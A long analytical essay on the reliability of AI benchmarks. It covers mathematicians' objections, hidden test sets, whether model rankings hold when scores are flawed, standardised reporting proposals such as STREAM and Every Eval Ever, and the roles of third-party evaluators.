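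The most prominent objection is about harm to mathematics, not about measurement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration against using mathematical problems as benchmarks. They wrote that the companies' push to solve problems for this purpose was "detrimental to the science of mathematics". Tao (2026) posted the full declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

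In their view, the real aim of mathematics is understanding, and solving problems is only a means to it. When people solved a famous problem, the solution was a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has written them up properly, isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.

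This is partly an argument about construct validity. Solving a problem was good evidence of deeper understanding as long as people had to develop that understanding to solve it. If an AI system produces a proof that no one has yet understood, the proof still shows that the system can prove hard theorems, but it is much weaker evidence of progress in mathematics as the medallists define it.

Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had also warned that companies were using up a limited supply of good problems. In remarks quoted by Willison, he wrote that even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Tao was not a longtime opponent of AI. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) notes that he had appeared in a promotional video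 for OpenAI a few months earlier.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some prominent mathematicians disagreed with it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) accepted that mathematics faced a crisis but objected to treating understanding as its only proper goal. Many mathematicians, Gowers included, are mainly interested in solving problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers disclosed having free early access to OpenAI's models but receiving no payment from the company.

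Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, was blunter in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), predicting that the medallists' objections "will not age well" because ideas of what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen's employer competes in this race, but the example is fair.

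Frank Calegari was more optimistic after OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on October 6. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) called the release a watershed, though the papers were "atrociously written" and some were wrong. They had also barely touched the central problems of the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking different areas of mathematics. Calegari argued that even if AI had solved all of those problems, it would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. The number of problems AI has solved is therefore a poor measure of how much of mathematics it has mastered.

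### Secrecy and scrutiny

Secrecy protects a test from leaks but also keeps outsiders from finding its errors. Epoch, for example, kept most of FrontierMath's problems private and found the wrong answers only when it ran its own review.

Publishing part of a test is a sensible compromise. Google DeepMind released about 20% of Humanity's First Exam, roughly 109 prompts chosen to represent the different kinds of question. If outsiders checked all of them and found no errors, the error rate in the hidden part would probably be below about 3%, provided Google DeepMind hadn't reviewed the public prompts more carefully. Comparing a model's scores on the two parts can also help reveal a leak.

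Google DeepMind is also trying to make hidden tests more trustworthy. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models. If the method works as its name suggests, a developer could submit a model without seeing the tasks, and the tester could run it without seeing the model's inner workings. This wouldn't correct a wrong answer key, so someone other than the test's owner would still have to read the tasks.

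## Whether rankings hold when scores do not

Someone who defends benchmarks can concede almost every fault described so far and still argue that the rankings may be right, just as a ruler with the wrong markings still shows which of two sticks is longer. Many readers of a launch table want the ranking more than the scores themselves.

### Level, order and trend

People use scores to support three kinds of claim. A claim about *level* concerns one model, such as "this model solves 80% of such tasks". A claim about *order* compares models, such as "A is better than B". A claim about *trend* concerns change over time, such as "the best models halve their failures every year". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that each use of a score rests on its own assumptions, and works out those assumptions for image recognition, weather forecasting and predicting people's life events.

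Suppose a faulty grader makes a share *f* of a benchmark's tasks impossible to pass. A model that solves a share *p* of the remaining tasks scores (1 − *f*)*p*. If *f* is 30%, models that solve 80% and 70% of the remaining tasks score 56% and 49%. Both scores are far too low, but the ranking is correct. A trend would also keep its direction, though each gain would look smaller than it was.

Even when benchmark scores are wrong, the ranking of models can still be right if the faults affect all models alike. Leaked benchmark answers can reverse a ranking because only some models benefit from them. Trends in scores remain reliable if the faults stay the same over time.

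| Fault | Level | Order | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model can pass | Too low | Usually survives | Direction survives |
| Tests that accept wrong answers | Too high | Survives if all models benefit equally | Too steep if newer models benefit more |
| Leaked answers | Too high | Unreliable if exposure differs | Too steep if newer models saw more |
| Different harnesses, effort or hardware | Often too low | Unreliable | Mixes better models with better set-ups |
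| Chance and the choice of tasks | Off by several points | Unreliable for close models | Little harm over large gains |
| Publishing only the best results | Too high | Unreliable if companies differ | Distorted if the habit grows |
| Saturation | Survives for those tasks | Cannot separate the leaders | Flattens |
| A test narrower than its name | Holds only for the narrow ability | Same | Same |

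### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the scientific case for rankings in a 2026 book on benchmarks, though he also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test questions secret. They published them online and competed on them for years, but image recognition still improved enormously.

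Hardt's explanation, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is that the competition depended on rankings, which held up much better than scores. CIFAR-10 tests whether a program can sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. ImageNet is a far harder test that requires a program to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer. Researchers later found that popular models rank in largely the same order on both tests, and that the ImageNet order carries over to many other image collections.

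The most demanding check used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that its makers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. They trained all the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

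Language tests also offer some evidence that rankings can hold when scores change. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) varied the make-up of the test data, which affected rankings less than scores, although changes in difficulty and noise still produced clear inconsistencies. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. The models ranked in a similar order at sorting texts by subject on a synthetic collection and on two real ones.

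But every design in the ImageNot experiment trained on the same pictures, so the ranking compared only the designs. The models in launch tables train on different data, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each choose and keep private, and customers compare the finished products. Hardt accepts that this threatens rankings as well as scores, because a worse model may rank higher if it was trained more heavily for the test.

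### Equal practice before the test

Karpathy complained about teams that train models on tasks resembling a benchmark's. Researchers have a more neutral name for this practice, "training on the test task". Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, stress that it isn't malpractice but argue that it still distorts comparisons between models.

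If some models have been trained for a benchmark and others haven't, one remedy is to give them all the same extra training before testing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models and 24 benchmarks that each had at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, they briefly trained a separate copy of every model on the benchmark's examples, then tested it on the benchmark's separate test questions. This produced 1,464 retrained models.

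Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Without the extra practice, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they disagreed on the order of about 24% of model pairs, ignoring ties. With the practice, tau rose to 0.76 and disagreement fell to about 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, which one would expect to agree anyway, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

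The extra training itself may have made the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had come out. Among models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure before the extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (an average tau of 0.78). This suggests that the extra training mostly revealed differences that were already there.

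The models in this study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and such a wide range makes it fairly easy to agree on which models are better. But the range was the same before and after practice, so it can't explain the improvement. A more important limit is that the method measures what a model could do after adaptation. That is useful to a company that plans to train an open model on its own data, but a company that will use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs now.

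The result also depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) retrained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model practises first on that example, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, where it is rewarded for giving its own most frequent answer across repeated attempts. After models practised on half the questions, they scored nearly the same on that half as on the other.

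Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with versions that other researchers had trained further. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the original's, though some of that gap may reflect different test set-ups, since the scores came from different papers. After equal practice the gap almost vanished, but one group of models, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

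Neither method can settle an argument about the newest commercial models. Outsiders often can't retrain them, and many benchmarks no longer come with training examples. The companies could run the test on their own models, but outsiders would have to trust that every company had applied the same practice in the same way.

### FrontierMath after its corrections

FrontierMath provides a rare before-and-after test, on recent commercial models, of the defence that rankings hold even when scores do not. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems, rankings stayed similar and scores were "higher across the board". If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version, and a true ten-point gap between two models would have looked like about six points.

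The errors could badly damage claims about models' absolute performance, as an earlier Epoch AI estimate shows. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch estimated how many problems were truly too hard for AI. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach, which amounts to subtracting that 10% from the 30% that models seemed unable to solve. With an error rate of 42%, the same subtraction would leave nothing.

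The order of the models held up much better than their scores, but this is weaker support for close rankings than it sounds. "Similar" is not a precise measure of how well the order held, and models 30 points apart easily stay in order. Claude Fable 5 led the new version with 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4, which now has 43 problems. Epoch normally reports scores on the 41 that it keeps private. If those 41 problems are treated as a sample, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way.

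Correcting an answer key also doesn't fix unequal access. Epoch AI states that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. An Anthropic model still ranked first, so that access can't have determined which company led, but outsiders can't tell whether it affected the size of the lead.

### Trends from many imperfect tests

Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so measuring a long-term trend requires linking several of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that currently uses nine tests, and lists 14 others as "legacy", including MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025.

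A standard way to connect tests comes from school examinations, where statisticians call it item response theory. It estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test, and in its simplest form assumes that the expected score is

1/(1 + e^−(*C* − *D*))

When the same model takes two tests, its scores show how much harder one test is than the other. Suppose model A scored 90% on an old test and 40% on a new one, while model B took only the new test and scored 60%. The formula puts B's ability 0.81 units above A's and predicts that B would have scored about 95% on the old test. This works only if one general ability explains most of the results and each test's difficulty stays the same. If answers leak, a test becomes easier for later models, and the formula attributes their higher scores to greater ability.

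There is good evidence that combining benchmarks makes rankings more reliable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts at nine agentic benchmarks. They estimated how reliably different test designs would rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means differences in results reflect only lasting differences between models. A single benchmark reached about 0.44, and spreading the same number of tasks across all nine raised this to 0.75. They also compared rankings with four benchmarks they had left out. A ranking based on their combined estimates agreed with these better than one based on a plain average of scores (an average tau of 0.79 against 0.46), although three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

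Adding weak models to an index that averages models' *ranks* across several tests can change which model leads. Suppose A beats B on two tests and B beats A on a third, so A has the better average rank. If two new models finish last on the first two tests but place between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that test and B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt points out that popular multi-task benchmarks are sensitive to weak entrants in this way.

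A model can also lead on overall score but trail on the tests that matter most to a particular user, such as a programmer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it trailed Fable 5.1, 164 to 167.

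METR's time horizons instead put different tasks on one scale by how long they take people. Fithian found that this scale is uneven, but a trend in time horizons can still be right when their level is far off. If horizons double every four months and METR overestimates all of them threefold, the measured doubling time will still be four months. However, a forecast of when models will manage month-long projects will be too early by log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, a little over six months.

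A trend in benchmark scores is unreliable if the error in them grows over time. Developers have probably become better at preparing models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and Wang and Heckel note that in earlier experiments, giving older and newer models equal practice removed apparent gaps between them. Practice can't explain all the recent progress, because AI has also solved research problems that had no known answers, but it could make progress look faster on a benchmark than it is elsewhere.

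### Where the defence breaks down

Most of the evidence for stable rankings comes from long lists of models, but most arguments about benchmarks are about the top of the list. Two rankings can agree almost perfectly overall and still put different models first. The 61 models in the equal-practice study form 1,830 pairs, and only ten of those pairs are among the best five. If a second benchmark reversed the order of those five and kept every other pair in the same order, tau would fall by only about 0.01.

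*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found worse disagreement between two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. In both, models score software vulnerabilities and work out who was behind an attack. Across the same ten models, tau was only 0.29 for scoring vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers, and some models moved by up to five places. The benchmarks differed in how they extracted answers from the models' text, treated attackers' aliases and awarded points. Yet a single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across the study's wider set of tasks, so the same models can be generally strong across tests even when their order changes.

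Leading models also score so close together that the known distortions can be larger than the gaps between them. Anthropic advises doubting any lead under three points on an agentic benchmark unless the set-ups match, and CAIS reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by running both in the same plain harness. Leaks and tuning differ from company to company, so their effects don't cancel out the way errors in a shared answer key do.

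Hardy and colleagues measured how much the harness matters to a ranking. When they ranked fixed combinations of model and harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. When they ranked the models themselves, it fell to between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. More tasks would hardly help, because with an unlimited number of tasks the reliability of a model ranking only approaches

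*M*/(*M* + *I*/*h*)

where *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *I* is the variance from some harnesses suiting some models better, and *h* is the number of harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing with 300 tasks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had just two or three harnesses, so these estimates are rough, but only testing with more harnesses reduces this source of error.

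### Decisions that can rest on a ranking

Rankings are reliable enough for a buyer who wants a shortlist. A model that trails by 20 points on several different tests is very unlikely to be the best choice, even if a third of the tasks are faulty. Rankings are most reliable when they compare complete products, such as a model in the coding tool that the buyer's programmers will use. Researchers who compare training methods can also rely on rankings if they control the training data or give every model the same practice. Several tests together are good evidence that models across the field are improving, but weaker evidence of how fast.

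Rankings are less reliable for choosing between the top two models in a launch table. Hardy and colleagues found that even after pooling nine benchmarks, the chance that one model was really better than the one ranked next to it was often close to 50%. When models are that close, price or a trial on the buyer's own work is a better guide than rank.

An employer also can't use a ranking to judge whether a model is dependable enough to work unsupervised, since the best model available may still fail too often. That judgment requires an absolute measure such as a score, but Hardy and colleagues found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined.

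Safety decisions also depend on a model's absolute level of capability. OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a model that ranks fifth can still cross one. A ranking helps only when a new model is clearly weaker than one the company has already assessed under the same conditions. Faults that leave the ranking unchanged are still dangerous, because they can make every model look less capable than it is.

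## What standardised reporting could change

To judge how capable a model is, and not just where it ranks, readers need to know how the tester got the score. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has two published scores on MMLU, 63.7% and 48.8%. As Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Every Eval Ever*, the testers used different harnesses. A reader who saw only one score would not have known how much the harness mattered.

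*Standardised reporting* means that testers publish the same facts beside every score, such as the harness, the model version and the number of runs. *Standardised testing* means that testers run every model under the same conditions, as CAIS does with a common harness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a standardised testing programme in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme grades models on exclusive data in selected areas. It will start with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, and they won't have seen the data in advance.

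Standardised testing produces scores that readers can compare directly, but somebody has to run all the tests, and the chosen conditions may suit one model better than another. Standardised reporting takes less work and lets companies use their own set-ups. Two fully documented scores may still not be comparable, but the documentation lets readers check whether they are.

### Who wants which facts

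Ganhotra, a researcher at IBM, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, any unstated requirements in the hidden tests, what the testers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the company would have to publish a second score for that part.

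The rule would also apply to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for rival models and did not say what the test contained or who had vetted it. Ganhotra's article appeared in November 2026, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, has accepted it. So far it is one researcher's proposal, and nobody collects or checks the audit trails it calls for.

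NIST has more authority but has moved slowly. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the guide, drawing on its work testing models with American AI companies. It covers how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. Following it is voluntary. Comments closed on March 31, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In November, the agency opened comments on a different draft, about measuring how much AI improves what people can do, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.

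Other governments already refer evaluators to the unfinished AI 800-2 guide. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July. That document, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results or how to run agentic evaluations, which make up much of recent launch tables. For agentic evaluations, it directs readers to AI 800-2 and other sources.

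STREAM is the most detailed of the proposals, and the only one designed for dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Some of its 28 criteria are familiar, such as reporting the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how the testers brought out the model's ability, and how human experts scored. Others concern the company's judgement, such as reporting what result would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

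Leading companies do not appear to have formally adopted STREAM. Its scoring guide lets anyone grade a company's report, but the grade measures only how well the company described its tests, so a badly designed test could earn full marks.

Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, is a shared file format with a public database. Each record has four main blocks: who ran the test and where the result came from, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A fifth, optional block holds the model's individual answers.

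The block on what a score means is useful because the same metric can be calculated in different ways. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. Some programs count *N* in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, with the same total error, counting tokens gives 5.47 and counting words gives 8.79. If two papers reported these numbers as perplexity, a reader could think they came from different models, one far better than the other.

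The format launched in February 2026, and by May the database held more than 200,000 results. About 150 researchers gave feedback on the format. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a record on a model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A program checks each new record for missing fields and wrong data types, but it can't verify the score. Batzner and colleagues let contributors leave most fields blank because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results.

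These proposals overlap little. Ganhotra's trail mainly documents the benchmark, STREAM documents what a result implies about danger, and Every Eval Ever documents the evaluation run. STREAM's checklist has no separate item for leaked answers or hardware. A company could also satisfy the whole checklist and still publish only the best score from 20 private versions of a model.

### A score with its full record

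Suppose an invented company, Northfield, advertises that its model Heron 2 scored 71.0% on PatchTest, an invented bug-repair benchmark, ahead of a rival's 69.0%. A full report entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Build of October 3, 2026, the same one that customers get | Testing one model and selling another |
| Benchmark version | PatchTest 2.1, 420 public tasks | Comparing scores from different sets of tasks |
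| Grader | The benchmark's hidden tests. Engineers reviewed 50 passes and 50 failures, and found 3 and 6 wrongly graded | Tests that are too lenient or too strict |
| Harness | Northfield's own, version 1.8, with published instructions. Score in the benchmark's plain harness: 64.5% | A score that owes much to the harness |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum. Score at the default setting: 66.0% | Advertising results that customers won't get by default |
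| Budgets | 2 hours and 2 million tokens per attempt. 60 of 2,000 attempts ran out | Limits that hide ability, or unusually generous ones |
| Hardware limits | 8 GB of memory guaranteed, 24 GB at most. 14 attempts crashed and count as failures | Failures that are the machine's fault |
| Number of runs | 5 attempts at each of 400 tasks. Single runs scored from 69.5% to 72.5% | A lucky run |
| 95% interval | ±4.0 points, treating the tasks as a sample | A lead that chance could explain |
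| Leak checks | No network or later project history. A search of the training data flagged 60 tasks. Score on the other 340: 68.5% | Copied or remembered answers |
| Excluded tasks | 20, because their software would not install | Leaving out tasks that the model fails |
| Private versions tried | 12 on these tasks. The five runs took place after Northfield had chosen one | Publishing the luckiest of many results |
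| Source of the rival's score | The rival's launch page: its own harness, one run, all 420 tasks. Effort and hardware unknown | A comparison between unequal set-ups |

The line on excluded tasks matters because counting those tasks could reverse the advertised ranking. Heron 2 solved 284 of 400 tasks on average, but the rival's score covers all 420. If Heron 2 had failed the 20 missing tasks, it would have scored 67.6% and come second. If it had solved them all, it would have scored 72.4%. Even without the exclusions, the 2-point lead would have been weak evidence, because the interval was 4 points either way.

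If luck between attempts causes about a quarter of the variation, that interval would have been ±4.4 points with a single attempt per task, so five attempts helped only a little. Northfield should also name its statistical method. In AI 800-3, NIST tested a more elaborate method on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often estimates the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

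The leak check is harder to interpret. Heron 2 solved 85% of the flagged tasks and 68.5% of the rest, which could mean that it remembered some answers or that the flagged tasks were easier. Choosing from 12 private versions also leaves some doubt. Fresh runs remove the luck of a single run, but Northfield still picked the version that happened to suit these particular tasks.

Adding up these corrections would not give Heron 2's "true" score, because they overlap. Some of the tasks it remembered may also be ones it fails in the plain harness. But a buyer who plans to use the default settings now knows to expect a score closer to 66% than 71%, and a safety team knows that 60 attempts might have succeeded with more time.

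### What companies leave out

Published scores rarely come close to this level of detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a tool that combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of the benchmarks and marks what is missing. They looked for a bare minimum: the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agentic tests. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. None of the agentic results included the run's limits.

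Developers' own reports included the fewest basic settings. The researchers found 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, and the developers' had 0.0%.

The problem is probably smaller than the zero suggests. Volunteers and automatic converters fill in the database, so a blank may mean that nobody copied a setting out of a long system card. The finding is therefore better evidence that the settings are hard to find than that companies never publish them. Temperature and answer length also matter less than effort or the harness to someone reading a launch table.

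In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the biological and chemical tests in three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which they had helped write. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test, but only 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or concrete results that would have changed its conclusion.

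Two of the gaps affected how dangerous a model looked. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated. OpenAI disclosed the format, but the harder version was not yet public, and readers couldn't have known how much the choice mattered.

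Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. The virus test comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version.

Companies score higher when the questions are broader. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models on topics such as safety testing and critical risks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The study also found 947 different section titles in the documents it analysed, with information about a model's use under 97 different labels. Even a company that publishes everything can be hard to compare with its rivals if they organise the facts differently.

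There is little evidence that disclosure changes what companies do. The three reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether it had an effect. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up on newer reports. Voluntary cooperation has also declined in at least one case. Seven of 23 companies provided the transparency reports requested for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compared with 14 companies the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

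One disclosure did change a test. After Anthropic published its measurements of how memory limits affect scores, Terminal-Bench used the same approach to set new limits. But Anthropic had measured a specific fault and proposed a fix, which is much more useful than a completed reporting form.

McCaslin and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine, the CONSORT guidelines, which specify what a report of a clinical trial should contain. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a medical journal can refuse to publish a trial that ignores the guidelines, whereas a company publishes its own launch post. Leaderboard editors come closest to having this power, since they could refuse a score submitted without its record. Reuel and colleagues decided against anything similar for their tool, which flags gaps but gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

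### Secrecy, cost and honesty

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full description of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would also help someone who wanted to build one. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore sorts information about these evaluations into three levels. Companies would publish their main findings, general method and results on public benchmarks, share detailed methods and threat scenarios only with trusted organisations, and keep specific vulnerabilities and private test data to themselves.

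Withholding sensitive details is sensible for biology, but it conflicts with STREAM's criteria on elicitation, because readers need those details to judge whether a low score means anything. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company give the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement in its report. The danger argument is weak for ordinary coding scores, since knowing the number of runs or the amount of memory wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

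Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle there. A company may have spent months on its harness, and Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial value is one reason companies describe their elicitation so vaguely. But most of the entry for Heron 2 reveals little that is commercially sensitive. Northfield could keep its harness secret and still publish the 64.5% score from the plain harness, so that buyers could see roughly how much its own harness contributed.

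Disclosure can also spoil a test by leaking its questions into training data. But publishing one sample question does little harm, as Reed and colleagues point out, and it can greatly help readers understand what the test measures. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 gave no example from a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", so readers couldn't tell whether it tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

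Some details are easy to report. A company already knows its model version, effort level and time limits because it had to choose them before running the test, and STREAM comes with a three-page template. Repeated runs, a second harness and a review of the grader cost more money, and staff often finish these reports under pressure just before a launch. A reasonable standard would require the basic settings for every score, and the additional runs and checks only for scores that a company advertises or uses in a safety decision. When companies leave this information out, outsiders have to pay to rerun the tests themselves. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agentic tests.

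The strongest objection to standardised reporting is that a dishonest company can fill in every field and still mislead readers. A longer form would not have stopped either of the companies that McCaslin and colleagues mention: Volkswagen, which manipulated its cars' emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

A standard reporting form would make deception riskier. A company that tried 12 private versions can now leave them out. If the form had a line for that number, the company would have to leave it conspicuously blank or enter a false number that a former employee could later contradict. Most faults in companies' scores so far also look more like omissions and carelessness than fraud, and a form is much better at preventing the first two.

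Publishing a model's individual answers goes further, because outsiders can then check the score. Batzner and colleagues reran three open models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer's score with the official records. On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked wrong, while their own run produced real answers, some of them correct. On another test, the two runs had used different questions, although both followed the same recipe. A table of total scores would have hidden both faults. But this check requires public answers, and publishing them for a secret test could reveal its questions.

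## What third-party evaluators could change

A completed reporting form is still the company's own account. If Northfield, the invented company, tried 60 private versions of its model and wrote "12" on the form, nobody outside the company could tell. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre.

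Third-party evaluators could check a company's account, but they do very different jobs. Epoch AI can rerun a benchmark on a released model without permission, while METR has staff working inside Anthropic's offices.

### Four kinds of outside check

| Kind of check | Example | Access it needs | What it can test about a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning public benchmarks | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis | The model that customers get | Comparable set-ups, chance, copying during the test |
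| Testing unreleased models | METR, AISI | Early access, visible reasoning, loosened safeguards | Whether the developer brought out the model's full ability, and whether the test still has room at the top |
| Checking a developer's claims | METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Internal reports, records of every run, searches of training data | Grading, leaks in training, selective publication |
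| Auditing a company | METR's team inside Anthropic | Staff, systems and records over a long period | Whether the company follows its own rules for testing |

An evaluator that reruns public benchmarks can use the same harness for every model and repeat each test enough times to average out random variation between runs. It also limits selective publication, because it tests the released model and decides for itself what to publish. But it can't search the training data for leaked answers, and any faulty tasks will affect its scores too unless it audits them. An evaluator needs only the tasks, not access to the company, to judge whether a test measures the ability it is named for.

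*Testing an unreleased model* lets an outsider look for dangerous abilities before anyone can misuse them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR couldn't put an upper limit on its ability, so early access had not solved the problem of saturation. From these results and earlier trends, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

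METR had ten business days with the next version, Mythos 5.1, and could read its reasoning. But METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It used its own tests as a supplement. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming a company's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying extra expertise. METR drew conclusions from the 212 scores but did little to confirm them, so faults in Anthropic's measurements could have affected those conclusions.

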